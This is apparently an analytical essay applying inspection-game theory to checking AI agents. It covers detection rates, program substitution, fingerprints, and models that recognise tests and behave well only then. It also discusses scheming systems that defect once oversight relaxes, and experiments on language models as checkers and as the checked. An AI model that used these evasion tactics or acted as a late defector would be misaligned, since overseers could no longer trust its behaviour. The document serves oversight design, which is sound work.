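An inspector who reads a program's code perfectly still learns nothing about a different program that the seller runs instead. If the seller can switch programs with no risk of being caught, *d* is zero and no inspection rate deters the switch.

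An inspector usually has some chance of noticing a switch, and the seller will cheat in whichever way is less likely to be detected. Suppose a buyer finds a violation in the code half the time but notices a substituted program only 20% of the time. The seller will substitute the program, so the relevant *d* is 0.2. With a false alarm rate of 0.1, no inspection rate is then enough. Reading the code more carefully would not help until the buyer also got better at detecting substitutions.

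Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with material that disappears after they have verified it, but a second check at the end can reveal the loss. In an example from the IAEA's manual, a plant starts with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should have 700 left. The operator removes 100 units after inspectors have verified the opening stock. If the operator reports a final stock of 600, the accounts show 100 units missing. If it reports 700, inspectors can find the discrepancy by measuring the remaining stock.

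A buyer can check the seller's output by running the inspected code on the original input and comparing the results. This requires a program that gives the same output each time. It also misses actions that leave no trace in the output, such as copying the buyer's data. For those, the buyer needs control over where the program runs, for instance by requiring it to run on the marketplace's servers with no other network access.

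A cryptographic fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anybody edits the file. It can show that the seller has not altered the program since the inspection. But the seller's own computer could send the inspected program's fingerprint while running a different program, so the fingerprint has to come from hardware or an operator that the buyer trusts. It must also cover everything that affects the agent's behaviour, including its model weights, instructions and tools, because an unchanged program can download new instructions after the inspection.

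The IAEA's glossary describes two safeguards practices that suggest further precautions. Inspectors sometimes visit several facilities at the same time, so that operators cannot move the same material between plants and have it counted twice. A seller could similarly run one server properly and send every check it recognises there, so buyers should check ordinary deliveries. At some fuel plants, operators submit operating data to a "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice. An agent could likewise publish a fingerprint of its code and output with every job, before it knows which jobs the buyer will check.

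### When the counterpart randomises

A buyer may have the right program and still be unable to predict what it will do, because the program draws random numbers. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) study a player who can pay to learn the probabilities of another player's actions but not the result of the draw. In one example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, who will use a robot to invest it. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

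| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Robot defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that Alice doesn't have the option of partially trusting the robot. If she could pay $2,000 to learn exactly what the robot would do, simulation would support a deal, as it did with Bobble, but it wouldn't if she learned only the probability of each action.

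To see why, suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after seeing that figure. He can lower the rate as far as 100/120, or 83.3%, where trusting the robot earns Alice nothing on average. She needs a rate of 85% to recover the $2,000 she spends on simulation, but once spent, that money no longer affects her decision. Bob knows this, so he has no reason to stop at 85%. Alice would be paying $2,000 to find a deal that is worth nothing to her, so she doesn't simulate and walks out, as she would if simulation didn't exist.

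Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. The trust game meets this condition because Bob's robot chooses only after Alice has trusted it.

Partial trust changes the result. Alice might register the business in a country with higher taxes but more secure banks, which would lower the profit and limit what the robot could steal. The robot cannot tell which level of trust she has chosen. If it cooperates with probability *x*, full trust is at least as good for Alice as partial trust when

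20*x* − 100(1 − *x*) ≥ 10*x* − 25(1 − *x*), so *x* ≥ 75/85.

The rate is about 88.2%, although the paper gives 88.3%. Bob goes no lower because Alice would then switch to partial trust, which is worse for him. At that rate, the deal is worth about $5,900 to Alice on average, more than the simulation costs her.

In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88.2% robot but sometimes submits one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot, then gives full trust if it is the 88.2% robot and walks out if it is the one that always defects. When she doesn't simulate, she gives partial trust. If simulation costs $2,000, the payoffs imply that Bob submits the always-defecting robot 8% of the time and Alice simulates 31% of the time. She earns about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200, whereas both would get nothing without simulation. But the robot steals in about one encounter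 in six.

The intermediate option, partial trust, helps only if it offers a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust. Here Alice could gain 10 or lose 25 under partial trust, and gain 20 or lose 100 under full trust. Lending half the money on the same terms would not help, because it would halve both the gain and the loss. An agent that wants to use simulation against a randomising counterpart should therefore look for safeguards, such as a spending limit or payment in stages, that reduce the possible loss by a larger proportion than the profit.

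A buyer can also try to remove the randomness by supplying the seed for the program's random number generator. The buyer can then reproduce every draw and learn the actual action.

However, hiding the draw sometimes protects cooperation. In the startup example, one partner refused the deal because the other could simulate him and learn his password. If her simulation shows only that he picks the password at random, she can check his general plan without learning the password itself. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games where privacy matters, simulation that reveals only probabilities leads to better outcomes than simulation that reveals everything.

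### When the counterpart recognises the inspection

An agent that recognises a test can behave well during it and violate afterwards. Suppose a test would otherwise find every violation and raise no false alarms, but the seller recognises it with probability *r*. The detection probability is then 1 − *r*, and the required inspection rate in the running example is 0.2/(1 − *r*). If the seller recognises half the tests, the buyer must test 40% of the time. If the seller recognises more than 80% of them, even testing every time is not enough.

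Alice's test of Bobble's assistant has much less room for error. Her only penalty is refusing the deal, which is so mild that she has to detect a planned theft at least five times in six to deter it. The test therefore has to be very realistic, because if the assistant recognises more than one test in six, Alice cannot deter theft even by testing every time.

A seller can misjudge whether a deal is real or a test. Suppose it cheats only when a deal looks real to it. If 90% of real deals and 20% of tests look real, the buyer has to test 92% of the time. If only 20% of real deals look real, the same share as for tests, a rate of 24% is enough, because the seller passes up most of its chances to cheat. The problem is therefore an agent's ability to tell tests from real deals, not frequent suspicion in itself. An inspector can reduce that ability by building tests from real tasks or by making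 real deals look more like tests. These figures extend the running example and are not measurements of AI agents.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík et al., 2025) argues that test designers should allow for AI systems that understand their situation and reason strategically about it. Otherwise, good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of good behaviour in use. The paper proposes using game theory to examine the assumptions behind a claim that a system is safe because it passed a test.

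Some AI models already say during tests that they think they are being tested, which makes a good result hard to interpret. If a newer model breaks the rules less often than an older one on the same test, but says more often that it is being tested, the lower violation rate could reflect better behaviour, recognition of the test, or both. The model's written reasoning may help an inspector tell these apart, but only if the model needs to reason in writing and does not control what it shows. If it can solve the task without written reasoning, an inspector who relies on that reasoning has a lower *d* and needs other evidence.

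Recognition matters less for checks on finished work. If the buyer decides at random whether to re-run a job only after the seller has delivered the result, the seller has no inspection to recognise when it chooses whether to cheat. This protects a buyer who can still reject a bad result, but not Alice, who would discover the theft after her savings were gone.

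## Inspection rates under repeated dealing, learning and selection

Each side needs to know the other's payoffs to calculate the equilibrium rates in the running example, which are 20% for checking and 10% for cheating. Many software agents instead get their behaviour from an operator who keeps the programs that earned the most, or from a training process that makes an action more likely each time it earns a reward. These agents may match the equilibrium rates on average but be far from them at any given moment.

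### How selection moves the two rates

Suppose many buyers and sellers trade in random pairs. A share *p* of the buyers check every job and the others never check. A share *q* of the sellers always cheat and the others never do. From time to time, an operator copies a program that is earning more than its own. The replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, makes each type of program spread in proportion to its payoff advantage. With one equation per population, the running example gives

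rate of change of *q* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*g* − *p*(*g* + *f*)) = *q*(1 − *q*)(4 − 20*p*)

rate of change of *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*qL* − *c*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(50*q* − 5).

The last bracket in each line is the advantage, in cents, of cheating over complying or of checking over not checking. The other factors multiply to zero when a population has only one type left, because there is no other type to copy.

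Suppose 20% of buyers check and 20% of sellers cheat. The populations then pass through these four points and return to where they began.

| Buyers checking | Sellers cheating | Advantage of checking | Advantage of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5 cents | 0 |
| 40% | 10% | 0 | −4 cents |
| 20% | 4% | −3 cents | 0 |
| 7% | 10% | 0 | 2.6 cents |

At first, cheating is common enough to make checking profitable, so checking spreads. By the time 40% of buyers check, cheating loses money, and it becomes rare. Buyers who check now spend more than they save, so buyers who don't check replace them, and cheating returns once few buyers check.

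The rates overshoot because whether each one rises or falls depends only on the other. When the share of cheats has fallen to its equilibrium level of 10%, twice as many buyers are checking as in equilibrium, so cheating keeps falling. When checking has returned to its equilibrium level of 20%, cheating is down to 4%, so checking keeps falling too. The overshoot never shrinks, because the equations keep the quantity *p*^*g* × (1 − *p*)^*f* × *q*^*c* × (1 − *q*)^(*L*−*c*) constant. Populations circle the equilibrium forever unless they start exactly there.

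Over a full cycle, the average rates are exactly 20% and 10%, and the average payoffs also equal their equilibrium values of 0 for sellers and −5 cents for buyers. Ishikawa and Fontanari point out that Tsebelis's result therefore still holds for averages. A larger penalty doesn't change the average crime rate, but it can change the peaks. One of their examples starts with half of the citizens offending and half of the inspectors inspecting. With a very large penalty, crime then rises to nearly 100% at the peak of each cycle.

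### Learning agents in the same cycle

The replicator equation also describes two individual agents that learn from experience. A common learning algorithm, multiplicative weights, raises the probability of an action according to its past payoffs. If it adjusts in very small steps, it follows the replicator equation. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that a family of such algorithms cycles in zero-sum games. The purchase isn't zero-sum, but multiplying the seller's payoffs by 2.5 and removing the parts of each side's payoffs that that side cannot influence makes it so, and changes only how fast the seller learns.

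*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) explains that the rates in such games don't converge, but their averages over time do. This matters when an operator trains an agent and then deploys its final version. If training stops when the buyer is checking 7% of jobs, a seller that keeps learning will soon cheat every time, and the buyer will lose about 47 cents per purchase. The operator would do better to deploy the average inspection rate from the whole training run, plus a margin.

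### What widens the cycles and what damps them

Real agents adjust in steps, which makes the cycles grow, and faster learning makes the rates less stable. Suppose each cent of advantage changes the odds of cheating or checking by 1% per round. Near the equilibrium, a cycle then takes about 166 rounds and is 13% wider than the one before. If each cent changes the odds by 10%, a cycle takes 17 rounds and is about three times as wide as the one before.

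Simulations show similar behaviour. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017), the cycles of a step-by-step replicator model lengthen over time and drift towards states where one action almost disappears. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that when a game's only equilibrium is mixed, learners can cycle through best responses indefinitely, sometimes chaotically. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, show that larger steps almost inevitably make the multiplicative weights learning rule chaotic, although they study congestion games, where players compete for shared routes or resources.

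In a small population, chance can end the cycle. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who only copied one another, so a strategy that died out could never return. Crime almost always disappeared when the penalty was very heavy, because the cycle brought the number of criminals close to zero and chance removed the last of them. It also disappeared when the penalty barely exceeded the gain from crime, because the inspectors who never inspected tended to die out first, leaving criminals no chance of escape. Crime was most likely to take over when penalties were moderate.

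Penalties therefore have some of the effect that Tsebelis denied, but this result depends on the copying rule. The chance of switching is the payoff difference divided by the largest possible difference in either population, so a huge penalty increases the divisor and makes inspectors change strategy more slowly. Cheating is also unlikely to stay extinct on a marketplace where anybody can upload a new cheating program.

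When there are very few inspectors, the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start. In this model a small group changes faster than a large one, so if crime is rare at first, all the inspectors soon stop inspecting and crime takes over. If crime starts above the level that makes inspection worthwhile, all the inspectors start inspecting and crime dies out. A marketplace with a handful of buyers and thousands of slowly changing sellers might therefore be more at risk of widespread cheating if its sellers are honest at first.

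The cycles die down if the inspector responds smoothly and without delay. Kolokoltsov and colleagues replace the population of inspectors with a single inspector, who sees the current crime rate and chooses the best inspection rate for it. Assuming that each extra inspection costs more than the last, they prove that the crime rate has one stable level between zero and 100%.

The earlier buyer whose checks cost from 0 to 10 cents fits this description because it makes the cheapest checks first. If 6% of sellers cheat, checks costing less than 3 cents are worthwhile, so the buyer checks 30% of jobs and cheating becomes less common. If 2% cheat, it checks only 10% and cheating becomes more common. Cheating therefore settles at its equilibrium rate of 4%. But if the buyer relies on old figures, it responds too late, and a long enough delay brings the cycles back.

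Kolokoltsov and colleagues also find that social norms can make crime depend on past fines as well as the current one. Suppose cheating feels worse when few others cheat. An authority may then cut fines several times with little effect, until one more cut destroys the norm and crime jumps. Restoring the previous fine isn't enough to bring the norm back; that takes a higher fine. Nobody has shown that AI agents have such norms, but AI sellers trained on records of what other sellers do could show a similar effect.

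### Learners who make mistakes

Rauhut and Junker simulated individual learners to explain their laboratory results. In each run, 1,000 inspectees and 1,000 inspectors met at random for 1,000 rounds. Every agent remembered all its past encounters, assumed that opponents would keep acting as they had on average, and chose the action with the highest expected payoff. No agent knew its opponents' payoffs. The rates swung widely around their equilibrium averages.

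Adding a little randomness to the decisions quickly shrank the swings but also shifted the averages. Rauhut and Junker tried two kinds of error. When agents made random errors in the whole decision, crime and inspection rates both drifted towards 50%. When they misjudged only how often the other side inspected or offended, each side's behaviour came to depend on its own payoffs.

Guesswork would have the same effect in the running example. Suppose the seller's guess of how often the buyer checks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. It cheats if the guess is below 20%, so it cheats in 20% of jobs. The buyer guesses the violation rate in the same way and checks if its guess is above 10%, so it checks 90% of jobs. A 30-cent deposit would lower the seller's cut-off to 10% and halve cheating. Errors can therefore dampen the cycles and make penalties deter cheating, but they also lead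 to far more checking than the equilibrium requires.

### An inspector who plans ahead

The inspectors discussed so far respond to past or present violations. An inspector that stays in the market for a long time can also consider how its checks today will affect cheating later. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model this as an optimal control problem, in which the inspector chooses a path of inspection rates over time while the inspectees keep copying whoever does best.

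In the running example, suppose a single buyer deals with all the sellers, and each cent of advantage changes their odds of cheating by 1% per round. The buyer should check every job while cheating is above a target level, which depends on the buyer's patience, and no jobs while it is below. Once cheating reaches the target, checking 20% of jobs keeps it there.

| Value of each round compared with the one before | Long-run inspection rate | Long-run violation rate | Buyer's loss per purchase |
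|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current round counts | 20% | 10% | 5 cents |
| 90% | 20% | 4% | 2.6 cents |
| 99% | 20% | 0.6% | 1.2 cents |

A buyer that can commit in advance loses 1 cent per purchase. A patient buyer gets almost the same result without having to convince anyone that it will keep a promise. Sellers respond to what cheating has earned, and the buyer keeps checking because stopping would lead to cheating that loses it money. Some cheating remains, because removing the last of it would require many checks that find nothing. These figures are calculated from the example's payoffs and have not been tested on AI agents.

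The buyer must also make up much of the sellers' trade. If it is one of a thousand similar buyers, its checks mostly protect the other 999. Each buyer then has little reason to check in order to reduce future cheating, and cheating stays close to 10%. A marketplace that checks on behalf of all its buyers would avoid this problem.

A shared record of inspections gives even a small buyer a reason to keep checking. Suppose a buyer expects to make 100 more purchases from sellers who can see its record. If the sellers stop believing that it checks, its average loss per purchase rises from 1 cent to 5, which adds 400 cents over the 100 purchases. Skipping a check saves 5 cents, so the buyer should check if skipping has more than a 1.25% chance of ending that belief.

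### When the penalty is losing a partner

If the same buyer and seller deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of ending the relationship can take the place of a fine. Suppose there is no deposit, and a seller that cheats keeps its payment even if a check exposes it. Cheating gains it 4 cents now. If the buyer finds out and leaves, the seller loses its profit of 2 cents on each future job. Deterrence requires

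inspection rate × 2 cents × expected number of future jobs ≥ 4 cents.

If the seller expects 50 more jobs, checking 4% of them is enough to deter cheating. The required rate rises to 20% if the seller expects ten jobs and to 100% if it expects two. With fewer than two, even checking every job is not enough. A seller that knows a job is the last has no future work to lose by cheating, so the buyer does better to leave the end date open or keep a deposit until the end.

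However, a buyer who is certain that the seller will comply has no reason to pay for a check. If the seller can't see whether the buyer checks, the buyer can also skip it without consequences. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2008), in *The folk theorem for repeated games with observation costs*, study this problem in a general model. After each round, every player can pay to learn exactly what the others did, and nobody sees who has paid. A familiar strategy, cooperating until someone defects and never cooperating after that, fails because it gives players no reason to pay for the information.

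Sufficiently patient players can provably still cooperate, however much it costs to check on one another, because they need to check only rarely. More exactly, almost any set of average payoffs that the game allows can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to.

Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) describe the strategies in an earlier version of the paper. Players mostly cooperate, but each occasionally makes a small, tempting deviation so that inspections have something to find. After they act, a public random draw decides whether everyone should inspect. If they find a deviation, they sometimes end cooperation for good, just often enough to cancel the gain from deviating. As in the buyer's condition, the short-run gain equals the chance of being found out and punished multiplied by the value of the lost relationship.

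Players have a reason to look only if what they learn affects what they should do next, so random deviations alone aren't enough. The strategies therefore include an examination. After a round in which everyone should have looked, the draw may pick one player to examine. That player's correct next action depends on what another player did, so it has to guess if it didn't look. A wrong action makes a third player, acting as referee, more likely to receive an unfavourable signal. The referee reports that signal through its own next action, and the report lowers the examined player's later payoffs. With only two players, the partner acts as referee.

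The theorem requires that players be patient, that they share a public source of randomness, and that each player's actions have some effect on the free but unreliable signals that others receive. AI agents could use a simpler examination because they can send messages. For example, a seller could occasionally include a harmless, prearranged flaw and require the buyer to report it, much as a marketplace could plant bad results to test an auditor. Ben-Porath and Kahneman proved a similar theorem in 2003 for players who can communicate. But both theorems show only that such equilibria exist, and ordinary learning agents may never find strategies this elaborate.

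### Checking less after a run of cooperation

Han and colleagues study a much simpler rule, in which trusting a partner means checking it less often. Two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma for about 50 rounds. Each earns 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. A player loses 0.25 when it checks what its partner did.

Tit-for-Tat copies the partner's last action, so it incurs this cost every round. A trust-based cooperator starts the same way, but once it has seen three more cooperative actions than defections, it cooperates automatically and checks only 25% of rounds. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to Tit-for-Tat permanently. Two Tit-for-Tat players earn an average of 0.75 per round, while two trust-based cooperators earn about 0.93.

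Han and colleagues put both strategies into a simulated population of 100, along with unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and late defectors, which cooperate until they have earned trust and then always defect. Players tended to copy whoever earned more, and occasionally a new strategy appeared at random.

Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when a check cost between 0 and about 0.3. If checks were free, Tit-for-Tat also did well, because trust then saves nothing. At higher costs, unconditional defection became the most common strategy, although cooperation was still more common than it would have been without the trust-based strategies. Longer relationships also favoured trust. When relationships lasted only about 20 rounds and the stakes were 1,000 times as high, late defectors dominated. Han and colleagues explain that a late defector gains a large advantage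 just after earning trust, and that a short relationship leaves cooperators too few rounds to make up for it.

The best checking rate lay between the extremes, because frequent checks waste money and rare ones give late defectors more time. At a 25% rate, a late defector gets away with about four rounds of defection and earns about 10 over the whole relationship, compared with 46 for a player that keeps cooperating. By the paper's payoff formulas, defecting late earns more than cooperating only when the partner checks fewer than about 3.5% of rounds. In the simulations, late defectors replaced trusters who checked too rarely when checks had a moderate cost. When checks cost little, trusting with too few checks could make cooperation rarer than with Tit-for-Tat alone.

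The model makes the pessimistic assumption that late defectors know exactly when their partner begins to trust them. A buyer can make this knowledge harder to exploit by varying how many clean results it requires before trusting a partner and by hiding which later jobs it checks.

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, extend the model to players who sometimes defect by mistake. Tit-for-Tat punishes every mistake, so two Tit-for-Tat players can get stuck retaliating against each other. A truster overlooks mistakes in the rounds it doesn't check. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust-based strategies increased cooperation the most when 2–3% of actions were mistakes. In Stag Hunt games, where cooperation is the best response to a cooperating partner, trust helped only if players made mistakes.

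Perret and colleagues compare late defectors to scheming AI systems, which appear to share their developers' goals during training and pursue different ones once oversight relaxes. A clean record is weak evidence that a system isn't scheming, because a scheming system would behave well until the developer began to trust it. The record can still justify checking less often than at the start, because it rules out agents that cheat immediately. But the later inspection rate must stay high enough to make defection unprofitable, given what the agent would still lose if caught. If it would lose little, it isn't safe to stop checking, however long the agent has behaved well.

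Both trust models fix the checking rate and the number of rounds before trust begins, so they can't show how trusters would evolve. In a population of cooperators, a truster that checked 20% of rounds would earn slightly more than one that checked 25%, and one that checked 15% would earn more still. If operators kept copying the more profitable version, checking could fall until late defection became profitable again, which would restart the cycle that the replicator equations produce.

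## Experiments with language models that check or are checked

Several experiments published in 2026 measured whether language models check a partner less once it has a clean record, and how they behave when a partner can check them. All the models tested are older than the current frontier models, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### How a reliable partner changes checking

In Chen's game, four agents, A to D, try to escape from a room by submitting a password made up of the answers to four arithmetic puzzles. Each agent starts with four coins and knows only its own puzzle. It can see which agents have endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see and solve another puzzle, or submit a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it.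 If nobody submits a password, one agent is eliminated at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and the others score nothing.

A, B and C ran on the same language model, while D followed a script that determined when its answer was wrong. Chen compared agents that had a summary of earlier games with agents that had no memory of them, to separate the effect of D's record from a model's general caution. The table gives the average number of checks that A, B and C together made per game, and the share of those checks that went to D's puzzle.

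| Model | Checks, no memory | Checks, D always right | Checks, D wrong once at the start | Share on D, no memory | Share on D, D wrong once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
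| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

When their partner never failed, the first four models cut their checks by about 60–85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks by less, and Chen gives conflicting statements about whether that reduction is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked.

D was scripted and had nothing to gain from a wrong answer, so the experiment resembles quality control more than an inspection game, and checking less was sensible. A strategic partner could have exploited the reduced checking. When D was always right, GPT-5.1 checked D's puzzle only about six times in 100 games. At that rate, deterring a partner that wanted to cheat would require a penalty when caught of about 16 times its gain from cheating. Gemini 3.1 Pro never checked D's puzzle, so no penalty would have been large enough.

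The order of the checks was also predictable. In the first round, agents without memory checked only the first two puzzles. They mostly reached the fourth puzzle, D's, in the second or third round. A cheat holding the fourth puzzle would therefore have been safe in any game that ended in the first round.

### What the models did after a failure

Agents had to infer D's errors from a teammate's conflicting answer to the same puzzle, or from the death of an agent that had submitted a password. When D failed only in the first of 11 games, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a much larger share of their later checks at D. Opus checked more often than it did with a perfect partner, but the share aimed at D was no larger than without memory. If the agents' errors are independent, concentrating checks on D wastes fewer of them on teammates that did nothing wrong.

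Chen groups Sonnet with Opus as a model that re-checks the whole team. But after a single early failure, Sonnet made no more checks than with a partner that never failed. It checked more when D failed in games 4 and 5 after a good start, making 2.9 checks per game instead of 2.2.

The models aimed a larger share of their checks at D when its two failures were close together than when they were far apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, and 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Chen argues that an agent that only counted failures would not behave this way, and suggests that two adjacent failures form a simple story in which D is unreliable.

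Part of the difference comes from how Chen averaged the games. The averages leave out games in which D was wrong, and when the failures were spread out, three of the nine remaining games came before the second failure. If the models behaved in those three games as they did after a single failure, this accounts for about a third of Sonnet's gap and more than half of Opus's. A sensible inspector could also react more strongly to clustered failures, because two wrong answers in a row may mean a lasting fault, while two scattered ones look more like bad luck.

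### When checking costs more than it saves

GPT-5.1 earned the most in all six of Chen's scenarios, from 3.8 coins per agent when D was always right to 2.6 when D failed in the first three games. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the least in all six, between 0.7 and 1.2 coins. In the scenarios where D sometimes failed, Flash's agents made three times as many checks as GPT-5.1's and submitted about half as many passwords. Only 44% of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's. Of the Flash agents that died, 99% died because nobody had submitted a password.

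The rules explain why so much checking led to poor results. Suppose an agent still has its four coins and doubts only D's answer. If it submits a password at once, it scores 4 if D is right and 0 if D is wrong. Checking first uses up a coin and a round. If nobody else submits a password in that round, the agent has a one-in-four chance of being eliminated, so checking is worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 coins. The agent should check only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that D is wrong. Without the risk of elimination, the threshold would be *c*/*L*, or 1/4.

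D was wrong in at most three of 11 games, or 27%, so on average checking D lost more than it saved. This calculation uses Chen's rules but is not in the paper, and it leaves out mistakes by the other agents.

Checking does not explain all of the difference in survival. Opus and GPT-5.4-mini made nearly the same number of checks, but 84% of Opus's agents survived compared with 75% of GPT-5.4-mini's. The sample was small, with ten runs per model in each scenario where D failed and five in each where it did not.

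### Language models as the inspectee

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* tested language models as the inspected player. Over 150 rounds, each model played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an algorithm playing the employer chose whether to inspect. The algorithm, a learning model that researchers had earlier fitted to human players, tracked how often the employee worked and allowed for the employee's reactions to its inspections.

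The paper's formulas imply that the employee earned 50 points for working in a round with an inspection or shirking in a round without one, and nothing otherwise. An employee that flipped a coin would average 25 points whatever the employer did. Three of the models played two versions of the game, one in which they simply chose whether to work or shirk and one in which they first predicted the employer's move.

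| Employee | Rounds worked | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 67 humans | 34% | about 27 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 26.6 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 23% | 22.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | not given | 14.2 |

GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did not earn significantly more or less than the humans, and all the other models earned less. Even the best players did only a few points better than they would have by flipping a coin, because the algorithm was adapting to them as they adapted to it.

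An inspection rate above the deterrence threshold works only if the inspectee responds to it, and the unprompted GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek did not. They shirked in at least 95% of rounds, even though they could see the results of the previous ten rounds. Their payoffs imply that the algorithm responded by inspecting almost two-thirds of the time, and any rate above half makes working the better choice.

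Asking the models to predict the employer's move raised every model's payoff by 7 to 9 points, but only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were about as accurate as a coin flip, so the prompt seems to have helped it mainly by ending its nearly constant shirking.

Sohail and colleagues then fitted three learning models to each group's choices. In the simplest, the employee repeats choices that have brought high payoffs. In the second, it bases its choices on an estimate of how often the employer inspects. In the third, called influence play, it also considers how its own choices will change the employer's next move. Such an employee might work for a while to lower the inspection rate, then shirk.

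Influence play best fitted the choices of the humans, GPT-5, and the prompted GPT-4.1 and Gemini. The best-fitting model for DeepSeek changed from the first to the second when DeepSeek had to predict what the employer would do. No learning model explained the unprompted Gemini's choices better than a fixed probability of working.

A good fit is weaker evidence than it may appear. The prompted Gemini's choices fitted influence play, yet it predicted the employer worse than chance. The best-fitting behavioral model for the unprompted DeepSeek implied that DeepSeek would work in 66% of rounds, but it worked in about 1%. Humans who gave more weight to their influence on the employer earned more. The researchers could not test this relationship properly in the language models, because copies of the same model behaved almost identically.

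The comparison with the equilibrium is also uncertain. The paper gives the employee's equilibrium rate of working as 50%, but under its formula for the employer's beliefs, the rate would be 20%, because that is where the employer becomes indifferent. Humans and GPT-5 worked at rates between the two.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Those models had fixed weights and could adapt only to the history in their prompts. Agarwal and colleagues trained both sides. In their theory, a solver gains Ω from a persuasive wrong answer, even if an audit exposes it. The solver receives *r*<sub>A</sub> unless an audit finds its answer wrong, in which case it receives *r*<sub>M</sub>. The auditor receives *r*<sub>catch</sub> for exposing a wrong answer, pays *r*<sub>fp</sub> if it audits a correct one, and pays *r*<sub>audit</sub> for every audit. If Ω is smaller than the gap between *r*<sub>A</sub>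 and *r*<sub>M</sub>, and a catch is worth more than an audit costs, the only equilibrium is

inspection rate = Ω/(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>)

share of good answers = (*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>)/(*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>).

Subtracting the second fraction from 1 gives a violation rate of (*r*<sub>audit</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>)/(*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>). In the running example, Ω is 4, the gap between the solver's rewards is 20, and the auditor loses 5 for each audit and gains 50 for each catch. With these payoffs, the formulas give the same audit rate of 20% and violation rate of 10% as before. If the auditor also lost 10 for each audit of a correct answer, the violation rate would rise to 15/60, or 25%.

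As in the penalty debate, punishing wrong answers more heavily reduces only the inspection rate. Learners also tend to circle this kind of equilibrium instead of settling at it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training to keep the two models near a point with good answers and few audits, even though that point is not an equilibrium.

They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or abstained. The other, the auditor, read the program and wrote a one-line test meant to expose a bug, or abstained. Running the program against reference tests showed who was right. After each of 80 training stages, a controller scored the pair on separate problems and chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next stage. The score was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that the auditor caught, 0.1 for an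 abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong answer that the auditor missed.

The share of all samples that the solver attempted and got wrong fell from 0.619 to 0.286. It ended at 0.598 with the default rewards held fixed, 0.608 with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and 0.622 when the solver trained alone.

Under the fixed default rewards, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time midway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor with less to find. The theory predicts this effect, but the solver's improvement can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's sampled answers to held-out problems were still wrong.

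The auditor may have been too poor at finding bugs to benefit from auditing. The default rewards gave it 1 for a catch, −1 for a false alarm and −0.15 for a test that missed a bug. Abstaining earned 0.05 if the program was correct and nothing if it was wrong. If 60% of programs are wrong, and the auditor's tests expose 20% of the wrong ones and falsely flag 20% of the correct ones, auditing earns 0.12 − 0.072 − 0.08, or about −0.03 on average, while abstaining earns 0.02. These rates are illustrative, but they show how an auditor that rarely detects violations can learn to abstain even when violations are common.

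Once the auditor was silent, the solver had little reason to be careful. The default rewards gave it 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for either an abstention or an uncaught wrong answer, so guessing could raise its reward but not lower it. Under the fixed rewards of 0 or 1, a wrong answer was also no worse than an abstention.

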